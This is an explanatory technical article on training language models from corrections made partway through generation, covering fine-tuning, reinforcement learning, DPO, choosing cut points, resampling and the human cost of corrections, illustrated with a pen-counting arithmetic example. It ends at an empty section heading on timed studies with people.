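# Training language models from corrections made partway through generation

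## What a mid-generation correction is, and how models are trained

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A person or program can therefore stop the model partway, replace a faulty passage, and let it continue from the corrected text, which is called a mid-generation correction. The purpose may be only to get a better answer that time, but the correction also leaves a record of where the model went wrong and what it should have written. Developers can train the model on that record so that it makes the same mistake less often.

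### Why a model can continue from edited text

At each step the model takes the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The generating program picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. As the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) sets out, the probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

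P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model computes each token's probabilities from the tokens before it, regardless of who wrote them. If an editor changes the fifth token, the model predicts the sixth from the changed text just as it would from text it had generated.

Chat models work the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, explains that a conversation is still a single sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each message begins and ends. To resume a half-written reply, the software leaves out the token that marks its end. Commercial providers decide whether to offer this. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for requests to its Claude models, describes how a reply can continue from a partial assistant message, but only some of the models support this and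 the rest return an error.

### The parts of a correction

Suppose a model has to count the pens in "3 boxes of 12 pens and 5 loose pens". It writes "3 × 12 = 36", then "36 + 5 = 31". A reader notices the mistake, stops the generation, replaces the second step with "36 + 5 = 41" and lets the model finish.

| Term | Meaning | In the pen example |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | The part of the output that stays unchanged before the point of correction | "3 × 12 = 36" |
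| Cut point | The position where generation stops, or to which someone rolls it back | The end of the first step |
| Correction | The short text that replaces the faulty text after the prefix | "36 + 5 = 41" |
| Continuation | What the model writes after the correction when generation resumes | "There are 41 pens." |

Some papers call the correction an "intervention". The model samples the continuation z from π(z | x, p, c), where x is the prompt, p is the prefix, c is the correction, and π is the model's probability distribution over texts, which the literature calls a policy. The model is not conditioned on the faulty step, so it continues as though it had never made the mistake.

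Where to cut is partly a matter of choice. The reader could also have kept "36 + 5 =" and replaced only "31". *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead splits a model's mathematical reasoning into steps at line breaks and replaces the first wrong step. The model first produces a complete rollout, meaning one full output sampled from it, and then finds the error by comparing the rollout with a reference solution, a known correct answer with its working. In the pen example, the rollout would have ended "There are 31 pens", and the cut would remove this sentence along with the bad addition. "Mid-generation" thus describes where the correction enters the text, and the error can be found after the output is complete.

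### How this differs from other feedback

Most feedback on model outputs concerns a finished text. A rater might give the pen answer zero out of one, or rank it below another answer. Either takes very little effort, but the zero applies to the correct multiplication as well as the wrong addition. *Bridging the Gap* describes a general trade-off in which simple formats are easier to collect but carry less information.

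Editing a finished output is much closer to a mid-generation correction, since an edit shows both the location of a fault and its replacement. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study people who use a writing assistant and fix its drafts for their own purposes. They point out that an edit can serve as a text to imitate, as the better half of a comparison with the original draft, or as a penalty, measured by how much the user had to change. All of this also applies to mid-generation corrections, which differ only in how the text after the error gets fixed. Someone editing the finished pen solution must change "31" in the addition and again in the closing sentence. If ten more lines had built on 31, the editor would have had to rework all ten. After a mid-generation correction, the model writes those lines itself, starting from the right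 number, though it may make a new mistake that needs its own correction.

Some methods fall in between. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, ask annotators to mark the passages they like and dislike in a complete response and to give reasons. The model then rewrites the disliked passages from left to right, and the training data pairs each version with the next. As in a mid-generation correction, the model does the rewriting, but it revises a response that is already complete.

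Finally, a user can wait for the answer and reply, "36 + 5 is 41, not 31." The wrong line stays in the conversation, and the model's next message is based on the question, the mistake and the complaint. Training on that exchange gives the model practice in repairing an answer after someone objects, which is a different skill from writing 41 the first time. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* that some chat software handles interruptions roughly this way, by inserting a new user message. In their own formal set-up, they stop the model's reasoning at a chosen point, insert text and resume. This is still not quite a correction in the sense used here, because none of the earlier reasoning is deleted.

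### From steering an output to training on it

The practice began in translation. Foster, Isabelle and Plamondon (1996) proposed that translator and machine should interact through the target text itself, arguing that the conventional form of interactive machine translation was not the best way to help skilled translators. They tested the idea by building a word-completion system and counting the keystrokes it saved. Later work usually cites the journal article that followed in 1997 as the origin. *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation* (Lam, Schamoni and Riezler, 2019) describes the protocol that became standard, in which the translator corrects the beginning of a sentence, the system predicts the rest from the corrected prefix, and the translator accepts the result or corrects it again.

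In that protocol, a correction improves the sentence on the screen but need not change the model. According to Lam and colleagues, the neural systems of 2016 did not update their parameters from the prefix. Several systems from the following two years learned from translators, but only from completed post-edits, which are whole sentences the translator has finished correcting. Lam and colleagues' own system updated from partial translations.

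In a forum post, a user named hok describes stopping a model early, fixing perhaps 10 to 20 tokens (a "steer") and resuming. The user asks whether "some kind of localized DPO" could make use of thousands of such fixes. Their impression is that a hundred small fixes take much less work than correcting a hundred full outputs, but the post contains no measurements. Whether small fixes can train a model as well as full corrections depends on how training turns text into changes in the model.

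### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a target text and adjust the model's parameters to make that text more probable. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is the sum over the target tokens of

−log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t. Say the model gives "41" a probability of 0.1 after "36 + 5 =", and treat "41" as one token. Its contribution to the loss is then 2.3 (with natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution falls to about 0.1.

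Each token adds its own term to the loss, so the sum doesn't have to cover a complete output. A developer can train on the correction alone and use the prompt and prefix only as context. The loss mask specifies which tokens count. One limitation is that the loss has no term for the wrong step. The probability of "31" after "36 + 5 =" falls only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one.

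### Reinforcement learning and the problem of credit

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own rollouts, without target text. A program scores the rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For mathematics, the usual score is a final reward r(x, y), which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Yang and colleagues describe the common version, in which the training program samples several rollouts for the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each rollout's reward to get its advantage. In general, an advantage measures how much better the expected result is after a given step than the average from the same prefix. With only a final reward, the method treats the whole output as one step and the prompt as the prefix. If one of four attempts at the pen problem succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct rollout has an advantage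 of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so in the attempt that ends in 31 pens, training lowers the probability of both "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 + 5 = 31", although the multiplication was right.

Finding which step caused a failure (or a success) is the problem of credit assignment. It hardly matters in a two-line sum, because other rollouts will contain the same multiplication followed by a correct addition, and the errors in credit largely average out. It matters much more in long reasoning. Yang and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to locate errors, and found that more than 60% of first mistakes in failed rollouts came after the fiftieth step. A uniform penalty on those rollouts also penalizes dozens of correct steps. A group of rollouts may also contain no successes, as was true of over 80% of groups at the start of training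 on a set of olympiad-level problems. All rewards in such a group are zero, so all advantages are zero too, and the model learns nothing from it.

One remedy is to estimate the value of each step by generating many continuations from it and counting how many succeed, but this takes a lot of compute for long outputs. Another is to train a second model to score individual steps. Even an accurate score can identify a bad step without supplying a better one. A correction supplies both the location and the replacement, but its quality depends on its author's judgement. The first line containing an error is usually a sensible place to cut, since later errors often follow from it, but a solution can also fail because of an earlier step that was true but unhelpful.

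### Direct preference optimisation

For many tasks no program can check the answer, and developers rely on comparisons instead. A preference pair consists of two texts for the same prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to many such pairs and then trains the language model against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the pairs directly. For each pair, the DPO loss is

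−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here:

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen text and y⁻ the rejected text.
- π is the model in training, and π(y⁺ | x) is the probability it gives to the whole chosen text.
- π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that does not change during training, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.
- Each logarithm of a quotient is a log-ratio. It is positive if the text has become more probable than under the reference model, and negative if it has become less probable.
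- σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive constant that the developer sets. It governs how strongly the method holds the model to the reference.

The formula comes out of the older approach by algebra. That approach seeks the model with the highest expected reward, minus β times a measure of how far it has drifted from the reference model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The best possible model π* for a reward r has a known form:

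π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a sum over all possible outputs that makes the probabilities add up to one. In practice Z(x) is too expensive to estimate. But solving the equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x), and the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences sets the probability that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ at σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ). Only the difference between the two rewards enters. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both texts and cancels. Putting the model in training in the place of π* and taking the negative logarithm yields the loss. There is no separate penalty for drift: as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint is implicit in the use of the reference model.

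At the start of training, π and π_ref are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen text and −3 for the rejected text. The bracket equals 5, which β scales to 0.5, so σ(0.5) is about 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, even though the chosen text would then be less probable than when training started.

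Rafailov and colleagues also show that each update raises the likelihood of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, giving more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. In their experiments, training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

A correction yields a preference pair with almost no extra work, with "36 + 5 = 41" as chosen and "36 + 5 = 31" as rejected after the same prefix. In the standard recipe, both texts in a pair are sampled from the reference model. Misra and colleagues observe that with user edits, only the original is sampled from the model and a person writes the other text, which affects both the theory and the results. The same is true of any correction that a person types.

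### Covariate shift

The text before the target can also cause problems. When a developer fine-tunes a model on textbook solutions, every line it learns to predict follows correct lines. In use, the earlier lines come from the model itself, and some of them will be wrong. If the pen question also required the total price at 2 euros each, a model that had just written "31" would have to continue from an error, which the textbook solutions never contained. Its next line is then more likely to be wrong too, and errors can build up over a long output. This gap between the situations a model was trained on and those its own outputs lead it into is called covariate shift.

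The natural response is to train the model on situations that arise in its own output. On-policy text is sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy text comes from another model or a person. In a mid-generation correction the prefix is on-policy, so the model learns what to write at the point where it tends to go wrong. The correction may be off-policy, particularly if a person wrote it, and the continuation then starts from a passage the model might rarely have produced. Because the error is deleted, "36 + 5 = 41" directly follows "3 × 12 = 36" in the corrected text, so the model gets practice in avoiding the mistake but not in noticing that it has written "31" and recovering.

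## Stopping, correcting and resuming an output

To collect a correction, a person or program detects a problem, chooses where to cut the output, writes the correction, restarts the model and saves a record. Mistakes in the early steps carry over into the later ones. For example, if the cut comes too late, the model continues from a prefix that still contains an error, even if the correction itself is good.

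### Deciding when to stop

The simplest rule is to stop at the first error. A reader can halt the model as soon as a wrong line appears, or wait for the complete output and then go back to the first wrong line. Yang and colleagues take the second approach in *InT*, with the help of a reference solution. Either way, the reader has to judge every line, which is easy for the pen problem but hard for a long proof.

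For some kinds of text, a program can check the lines instead. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, describe a checker for mathematics that works while the model is still writing:

1. As the text arrives, the program picks out each completed equation. It splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c, and skips definitions and equations that look like conditions to solve.
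2. A computer algebra system evaluates both sides. If the equation contains variables, the system substitutes sample values and compares the results.
3. If the two sides disagree, the program halts the model and deletes everything after the faulty equation. It leaves the equation in place and adds a sentence beginning "Wait, the line above is not correct", with the two values that disagree.
4. The model resumes from there. The program allows at most three such interruptions per question.

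Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds and runs on an ordinary processor while the model runs on a graphics chip. The model therefore writes little before an interruption, and the program discarded an average of 1.4 to 15.6 tokens, depending on the model.

The test set had 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each. Checking raised the share of correct answers from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Answers used 6–7% more tokens, mainly because the models reworked the faulty steps. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points among answers where the checker found a fault, and did not measurably change in the rest.

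The checker tests each equation separately. It would catch "36 + 5 = 31", but it would accept "3 × 12 = 36" even if the question had mentioned four boxes of pens. Depending on the model, it found a fault in 22–72% of the answers that were wrong without checking. It also interrupted 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 38% of that model's unchecked answers were wrong, so at least a quarter of the interruptions were probably in answers that would have been right anyway. Some of those faults may have been slips that the model would have fixed later, and others may have been false alarms, since an equation that looks false on its own can be true under a particular problem's assumptions. A developer who wants training data should therefore confirm a failed check before treating the line as an error. Elimelech and colleagues did not train any models, though they suggest that successfully corrected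 outputs could serve as training examples.

A simulator allows a more complete check. In *REPOT* (2026), a model writes a program that prints a list of moves, and the simulator plays them one at a time until a move fails. The method keeps the moves before the failure, and the model gets one attempt to write the rest, given those moves, the state they lead to and the error message. On a test set with deliberately inserted errors, this method recovered from 80.7%, compared with 20.7% when the model received only the error message. Natural errors may be harder to repair, but the gap suggests that a model benefits greatly from knowing which part of its work is sound.

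If no checker exists, the model's own variability gives a weaker signal. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes cutting a piece of reasoning partway, generating the rest again and comparing the two final answers. Correct answers come back more often than wrong ones. This helps to pick out suspicious outputs, but it doesn't locate the error. (Other systems ask for help when the model's next-token probabilities are widely spread.)

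Another option is to train a model to decide when to interrupt. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands over many steps. Before each action takes effect, a small second model lets it through, sends it back with advice, or pauses the agent to ask a human. GPT-5.5 produced the training labels by reading each proposed action and what happened afterwards, then judging whether an interruption would have made success more likely. Human auditors rejected 25.3% of the interruptions it proposed. The labelling rule accepts an imperfect action if the agent is already repairing the damage, so by design it can leave the first error unflagged.

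On a set of 50 programming tasks, the interrupting model raised the number solved by Qwen3-Coder from 15 to 22. It stepped in 242 times, and the researchers judged 109 of these interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. A competing method that gave feedback every five steps intervened 284 times, with three helpful interventions, and the agent solved only 10 tasks. Fifty tasks is a small sample, and each label is a judgement about an alternative that nobody ran. Still, the comparison gives little support to interrupting on a fixed schedule. (Some training methods do switch to an expert at random moments, but for a different purpose.)

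The best rule for finishing a task may not be the best one for collecting training data. If the agent usually repairs a certain mistake by itself, an outcome-based rule won't trigger a stop, so no correction of that mistake enters the data. Stopping at the first error would capture it, but would also cause many interruptions that don't help with the task.

### Choosing the cut point

After detecting a problem, the reader or program has to decide how much of the output to keep. One way to decide is to test many cuts. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and cut each one at ten equally spaced points. They sampled 16 continuations from each prefix, without adding any correction, and counted how many reached the right answer. In the traces they show, the success rate was high from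 the early prefixes, then dropped sharply and stayed low. A cut after the drop is too late, because the prefix already contains whatever made the attempt fail.

The token limit may also have caused the drop. The prefix and continuation together had to stay within the original limit, so a late cut left the model fewer tokens to finish. Later results in the same paper suggest that the limit mattered a lot in this setting. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, Jeon and colleagues' correction method was far more accurate than ordinary repeated sampling. With about 24,000, its advantage disappeared for both Qwen3 models they tested. Giving every continuation the same number of new tokens would make the measurement cleaner.

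A problem that the model can never solve also provides little information about cut points. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) therefore uses only the 131 questions that every compared model had answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. The procedure is otherwise similar, with prefixes at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of a wrong answer, and 32 continuations from each.

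*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for cutting at the first error. The researchers used another language model, given the correct answers, to find the first "wrong commitment" in a failed solution, meaning a false assumption, an unjustified leap or an improper simplification that restricts everything after it. Small arithmetic slips don't count. Human annotators agreed with the model in 93% of the 100 cases they checked. The researchers then compared three places to cut, with the same computing budget for each. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

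| Model size | Just before the wrong commitment | At a later attempt to check or repair | At a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 billion | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

The model's own attempts at repair are worse places to restart from, because by then the prefix contains a long argument built on the mistake and the continuation tends to go along with it. Random cuts probably do badly for a similar reason. 44.4% of the wrong commitments came in the first fifth of the solution, so a random cut usually falls after them. Even the best cut succeeded less than one time in five. A written correction can give the model a better idea, which removing the mistake does not do.

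Cutting at the first error can be too late, for instance if a model chooses a hopeless method in step 3 but makes its first false statement in step 40. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) suggests detecting such cases by sampling several continuations from the last valid segment before the failure. If at least one reaches the correct answer, the prefix still allows a solution. The paper found some failures that a new continuation could fix and others that persisted across continuations. When a failure persists, a reader can move the cut further back or write a correction that changes the approach. A handful of failed samples doesn't prove that a prefix is hopeless, though, because a larger number might include a success.

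The difficulty with coding agents is that errors stay hidden. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs and marked the error that decided each outcome, which need not be the first error. Half of the runs contained their decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the annotators saw no recovery, but it took until about step 16 for half to show an outward sign of trouble. Someone who waits for a failed test will therefore often have to go back several steps. Going back means restoring the files as well as the text, because deleting a command from the record does not undo its effects.

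The cut also needs an exact position. Paragraph breaks are a convenient choice because they leave a complete thought in the prefix, and a program can find them by searching for blank lines. They also tend to be places where the model could go several ways. In failed solutions from four models, Jeon and colleagues found that breaks made up only 2–3% of positions, yet 18–35% of the most uncertain positions lay at or within two tokens of one. (Pivotal token search goes further and looks for single tokens at which the chance of success jumps or falls.)

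They also trained a small network to choose among these breaks. For each failed solution, the training program tried eight cuts, sampled eight continuations from each and rewarded the cuts whose continuations succeeded most often. This required problems with known answers, but nobody had to label errors by hand. On average, resuming from the learned cut worked better than resuming from a random paragraph break or starting again. Chen and colleagues report a smaller benefit from predicting the cut. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% with predicted cuts and at most 54.1% with cuts fixed at a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the solution. For the 20-billion-parameter model, the figures were 73.9% and 73.1%.

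### Replacing, appending and resampling

There are three ways to continue after a faulty step, and each produces different training data. The pen problem again illustrates them.

| Operation | Text from which the model continues | Data it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the error | "3 × 12 = 36", "36 + 5 = 41" | A correct step to imitate, and a pair of wrong and right steps after the same prefix |
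| Keep the error and append a correction | "3 × 12 = 36", "36 + 5 = 31", "Wait, that should be 41" | An example of noticing and repairing a mistake |
| Resample from before the error | "3 × 12 = 36" | Several continuations by the model itself, each with a result |

**Replacing** a mistake gives the model clean text to continue from. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measured how much this helps the model with its next answer. In the task, the model writes the partner of each letter in a DNA sequence (T for A, G for C, and the reverse). Each partner depends only on the matching letter in the prompt, so an earlier mistake does not change the correct next letter. The researchers changed some of the letters in the models' partly finished answers, from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and had the model write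 the next letter. They then compared the result with what the same model wrote after its unedited answer.

On average, corrections raised the chance that the next letter would be right by about 12 percentage points, and corruptions lowered it by about 23. Across four versions of the analysis, the harm from corruption was between 2.0 and 6.6 times the benefit from correction. These averages cover edits of many sizes, so they do not compare one corrected letter with one corrupted letter. A given change in the share of correct letters had about twice the effect when it applied to the whole answer rather than only the last ten letters. If this holds for other tasks, fixing the most recent error will do limited good while older ones remain in the prefix, which is another reason to go back to the first error. The experiment covers only this one task, and its random errors may not resemble natural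 ones.

A variant of replacement changes a passage in the middle of an output and keeps the text after it. *Answer Engineering* (2026) uses such local edits to make a model follow a protocol. However, the kept text can contradict the edit. If the pen solution had already ended with "There are 31 pens", changing only the addition would leave a correct sum followed by a wrong conclusion. For training data, deleting everything after the correction is usually safer.

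**Appending** leaves the mistake in place, which is sometimes the only option. *RelayS2S* (2026) describes a spoken dialogue system in which a fast model begins the reply and a slower one finishes it. The user has already heard any error in the opening, so the slower model is instructed to correct it in the flow of speech, with a phrase such as "wait, I mean". The checker built by Elimelech and colleagues also appends, because its message refers to the faulty line. Appended corrections can teach a model to recover from mistakes, which replacement cannot, but training on every token would also teach it to make the mistake first.

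Both the content and the position of the appended text seem to matter. Jeon and colleagues added words such as "Wait", general instructions to try another way, and even the word "turtle" to the model's reasoning where it had been cut off. Success stayed close to the rate for continuing without added text. When they put the same text in a new user message, success rose substantially. They suggest that the model treats text inside its own message as part of its reasoning, and text from the user as an outside instruction.

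The token limit may also explain part of this result. The standard instruction was "Resolve this concisely", and if the cut fell inside the model's private reasoning, the program closed that section before adding the message. Both help a model finish within a tight limit, whether or not it has understood its mistake. Even an empty user message improved accuracy, which fits this explanation. The mathematics checker, by contrast, improved results with text inside the model's own message, but that text named the faulty line and gave two numbers that disagreed. The experiments used different models and problems, so they don't settle whether specific feedback needs its own message.

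In **resampling**, the model tries again from the prefix and a checker or a reader sorts the results, so nobody has to write a correction. All of the text is on-policy, and the share of successes estimates how promising the prefix is. A success and a failure from the same prefix also form a preference pair. However, the model must already be able to find a right continuation. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, more than four out of five attempts failed even from the best cut. It is sensible to resample a few times first and ask a person for a correction only if every attempt fails. This saves effort, but it also means that the human corrections come mostly from the hardest cases, which matters when judging what they teach.

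### Resuming from the exact text

A model receives text as numbered tokens instead of letters, and the same text can break into tokens in more than one way. Suppose a reader cuts the output partway through "pens" and keeps "pe". If "pens" was nearly always a single token in the training data, the model has rarely been trained on the fragment and may not complete it as expected. Spaces cause the same problem less visibly. Many systems attach a space to the word that follows it, so a prefix ending in a space can rule out the model's usual next token.

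The remedy is to cut between tokens, preferably at the end of a word or line, and to keep the original token numbers for the prefix. Converting the prefix to text and back can change the numbers even though the text looks identical. Jeon and colleagues choose cuts with a network that receives the token sequence the model produced, without this conversion. Their models share a vocabulary in which a blank line is a single token, so a cut after a blank line never splits a token.

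With a chat model, the software must also leave out the token that ends the message, or the model starts a new message instead of continuing the old one. A record used for training may contain only the prefix and the correction, because nobody let the model continue. If the training software adds an end token to that record, the model learns to stop after "36 + 5 = 41" without stating the answer. The model also learns to stop too early if a continuation ran into the token limit and the software marks it as complete. An end token belongs in the training text only where the answer ends, but if a developer removes end tokens everywhere, the model gets no practice in stopping.

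Resuming usually takes little computation, because the software can reuse earlier work. While a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. After a cut, the results for the prefix remain valid, so the model only has to process the correction before it continues. If an editor changes a passage in the middle and keeps the text after it, the software must recompute everything from the change onwards. Even with a simple cut, resuming can save a smaller share of time than of tokens. In a test by Jeon and colleagues, 16 attempts with corrections needed 36% fewer new tokens than 32 complete attempts, but only 15% less time, since choosing the cuts and processing the prefixes also took time.

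Reusing a cache can also change results. The small model that interrupts coding agents reads a history that grows with every step, so Zhao and colleagues tried keeping its cache between steps. Nearly half of its calls exceeded the input limit and lost their oldest text, after which almost nothing in the cache still matched. The cache covered only 29.8% of the input, and running time stayed about the same. Among 896 calls with identical input, 13 decisions changed, probably because of small rounding differences. The agent solved 18 of 50 tasks with the cache and 22 without it, so the researchers went back to recomputing everything. The four-task difference could be chance, but the changed decisions show that two runs on the same tokens can produce different decisions.

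Developers who run a model on their own machines control the token sequence and can resume from any text. With a hosted model, they can resume a partly written answer directly only if the provider accepts one. Otherwise, they can paste the partial answer into a user message and ask the model to carry on, but the model then continues from a different context and may repeat or rephrase the earlier text. Records made this way should be labeled if they go into the same dataset as true continuations.

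### What to record

A record should allow someone to rebuild the exact situation and try a different training method later. Saving only the final corrected text makes this impossible. The following fields cover most uses:

| Field | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Prompt, system instructions and chat template | They form part of the context from which the model wrote |
| Exact model version and sampling settings | The text is on-policy only for the version that produced it |
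| Original output, as text and as token numbers | The text is readable, and the numbers preserve the token boundaries |
| Cut point, as a token position | The same phrase may occur several times in an output |
| Discarded text | It supplies the rejected half of a preference pair |
| Correction and its author | A person, another model and a program make different kinds of mistakes |
| Reason for stopping | It separates a reader's judgement from a failed check or a learned decision |
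| Operation | Replacing, appending and resampling call for different training |
| All continuations and their results | Keeping only the successes would make the prefix look better than it is |
| Reason each continuation ended | It shows whether an end token belongs there |
| Time spent by the person | It allows a comparison of costs |

An editing program may overwrite the discarded text, and sampling again from the same prefix may not reproduce it. Without that text, developers can use the record to train a model to imitate the correction, but they can't compare the correction with the original mistake. The model version also matters, because once training has changed the model, its old outputs no longer reliably show where the new version goes wrong.

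For agents, the record also needs the state of the files and the result of each command. Zhao and colleagues' dataset stores the task, the history, the complete proposed action and the decision about it. It also stores what happened afterwards, but the interrupting model never receives this as input because it will not have that information when it is used. The dataset also includes actions that needed no interruption, some of them imperfect ones from which the agent was already recovering. Without these examples, a model learning when to stop an agent would see only cases where stopping was right.

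## What partial corrections cost compared with labelling full outputs

A mid-generation correction takes far less time than rewriting the rest of an output by hand. It saves much less time, and sometimes none, compared with fixing the errors in a finished output. "Labelling a full output" can mean either of these tasks, or just scoring an answer or choosing between two, so anyone who claims that corrections save time has to say which task they replace.

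### Where the time goes

For one correction, a person's time is roughly

words read ÷ reading speed + time to locate the error + words written ÷ writing speed + waiting time

and the developer pays for computing on top of this.

Reviewing outputs that need no edits can take more time in total than correcting the rest. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed nine eye doctors answering 144 questions from cataract patients. When the doctors could edit a model's draft directly, they took an average of 27.9 seconds per answer. They changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, which took 50.2 seconds each, so the other 110 must have taken about 21 seconds each. The doctors therefore spent more than half of their total time on drafts they left unchanged.

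To locate an error, a person has to judge the text as well as read it, and how hard that is depends heavily on the task. A wrong date is easy to point to if the reader knows the right one. In the long mathematical solutions that Yang and colleagues studied, most first mistakes came after the fiftieth step, so a person would usually have to check at least fifty steps before writing a correction.

Writing is slow per word, but corrections are short. The waiting time depends on the model. In the translation experiments of Lam and colleagues, six hours of computing covered 18,432 sentences with about 3.3 rounds of feedback each, or roughly 0.36 seconds per round. (The paper gives this figure as the time per sentence, but its calculation also divides by the number of rounds.) A large language model usually writes faster than people read, so the reader can start on the continuation almost at once,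 but the wait can be much longer if the model reasons at length first.

When people make the corrections, computing is usually the smallest cost. CH-Wang and colleagues describe the time and money they spent on model calls as negligible compared with human annotation. Computing may not be the smallest cost if the developer samples many continuations to score every step, as some methods for training process reward models do.

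Many studies count edits instead of measuring time, because edits are easier to log. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, by Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), measures the user's effort as the number of tokens inserted, deleted or substituted. Such counts are a reasonable but limited proxy for time. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between edit distance and time among volunteers who edited descriptions of videos. A related measure of how much the volunteers contributed had a correlation with time of 0.71 overall, but only 0.40 among those who had received the better drafts and changed little. Edit counts thus seem least reliable when edits are few, which is the usual case with mid-generation corrections. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, by Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021),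 studied more than 30 professional translators and found that better translation systems led to fewer changes, but had no simple relationship with editing time.

### A worked budget

Suppose a model writes 1,000 words and makes its first error at word 300. Assume that a person reads 250 words a minute and writes 40, locating the error takes no extra time, and the model responds instantly. These speeds are illustrative, and a technical text would take much longer to check.

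| Task | Reading (minutes) | Writing (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read to the error and rewrite the remaining 700 words | 1.2 | 17.5 | 18.7 |
| Read to the error and write a 20-word correction | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| The same, then read a new 700-word continuation | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Read the finished output and fix three 20-word errors | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Read the finished output and give it a score | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
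| Read two finished outputs and choose the better one | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |

The short correction is eleven times faster than rewriting the output, or about four times faster if the person also reads the continuation. Correcting and reading on takes only 18% less time than fixing three errors in the finished output, and giving a score is faster still. A hundred outputs would take about 31 hours to rewrite, 9 hours to fix once finished, 7.5 hours to correct and read on, or 3 hours to correct without reading on. The forum user hok's impression that small fixes take much less work fits the comparison with rewriting much better than the comparison with fixing finished text.

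If the developer trains only on the correction, nobody has to read the continuation, and the figure of 1.7 minutes applies. The label then covers only the first part of the output, whereas a score or a full edit covers all of it. If the developer also trains on the continuation, a person or a checking program has to check it.

There is good reason to check what a model writes after a correction, because repairs can make answers unusable. In *Logical AI OS* (2026), a small study of programs that make models follow instructions, 57 of 60 answers were usable before any repair, 45 after a local patch and 36 after the model rewrote the whole answer. Continuing from a good prefix should be less risky than a complete rewrite, but it still produces new text that nobody has read.

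The comparison with fixing finished text also assumes that one correction removes all three errors. This happens if the second and third errors followed from the first, as when ten lines of arithmetic build on a wrong sum. If the errors are unrelated and the model makes two new ones in the continuation, the person still reads 1,000 words and writes 60, which takes the same 5.5 minutes plus the waiting time. Each later error that the first correction prevents saves half a minute of writing. The total saving could be large for a long calculation, but there may be none for a list of independent facts.

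The time saved also depends on where the first error occurs. If it is at word 900, reading and correcting takes 4.1 minutes and rewriting the last 100 words takes 6.1 minutes, so the advantage falls from elevenfold to about 1.5-fold. Some errors only become visible at the end, for instance when the final answer is absurd. Reading all 1,000 words, going back to correct word 300 and reading the new continuation takes 7.3 minutes, longer than fixing the three errors in place.

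### Timed studies with people

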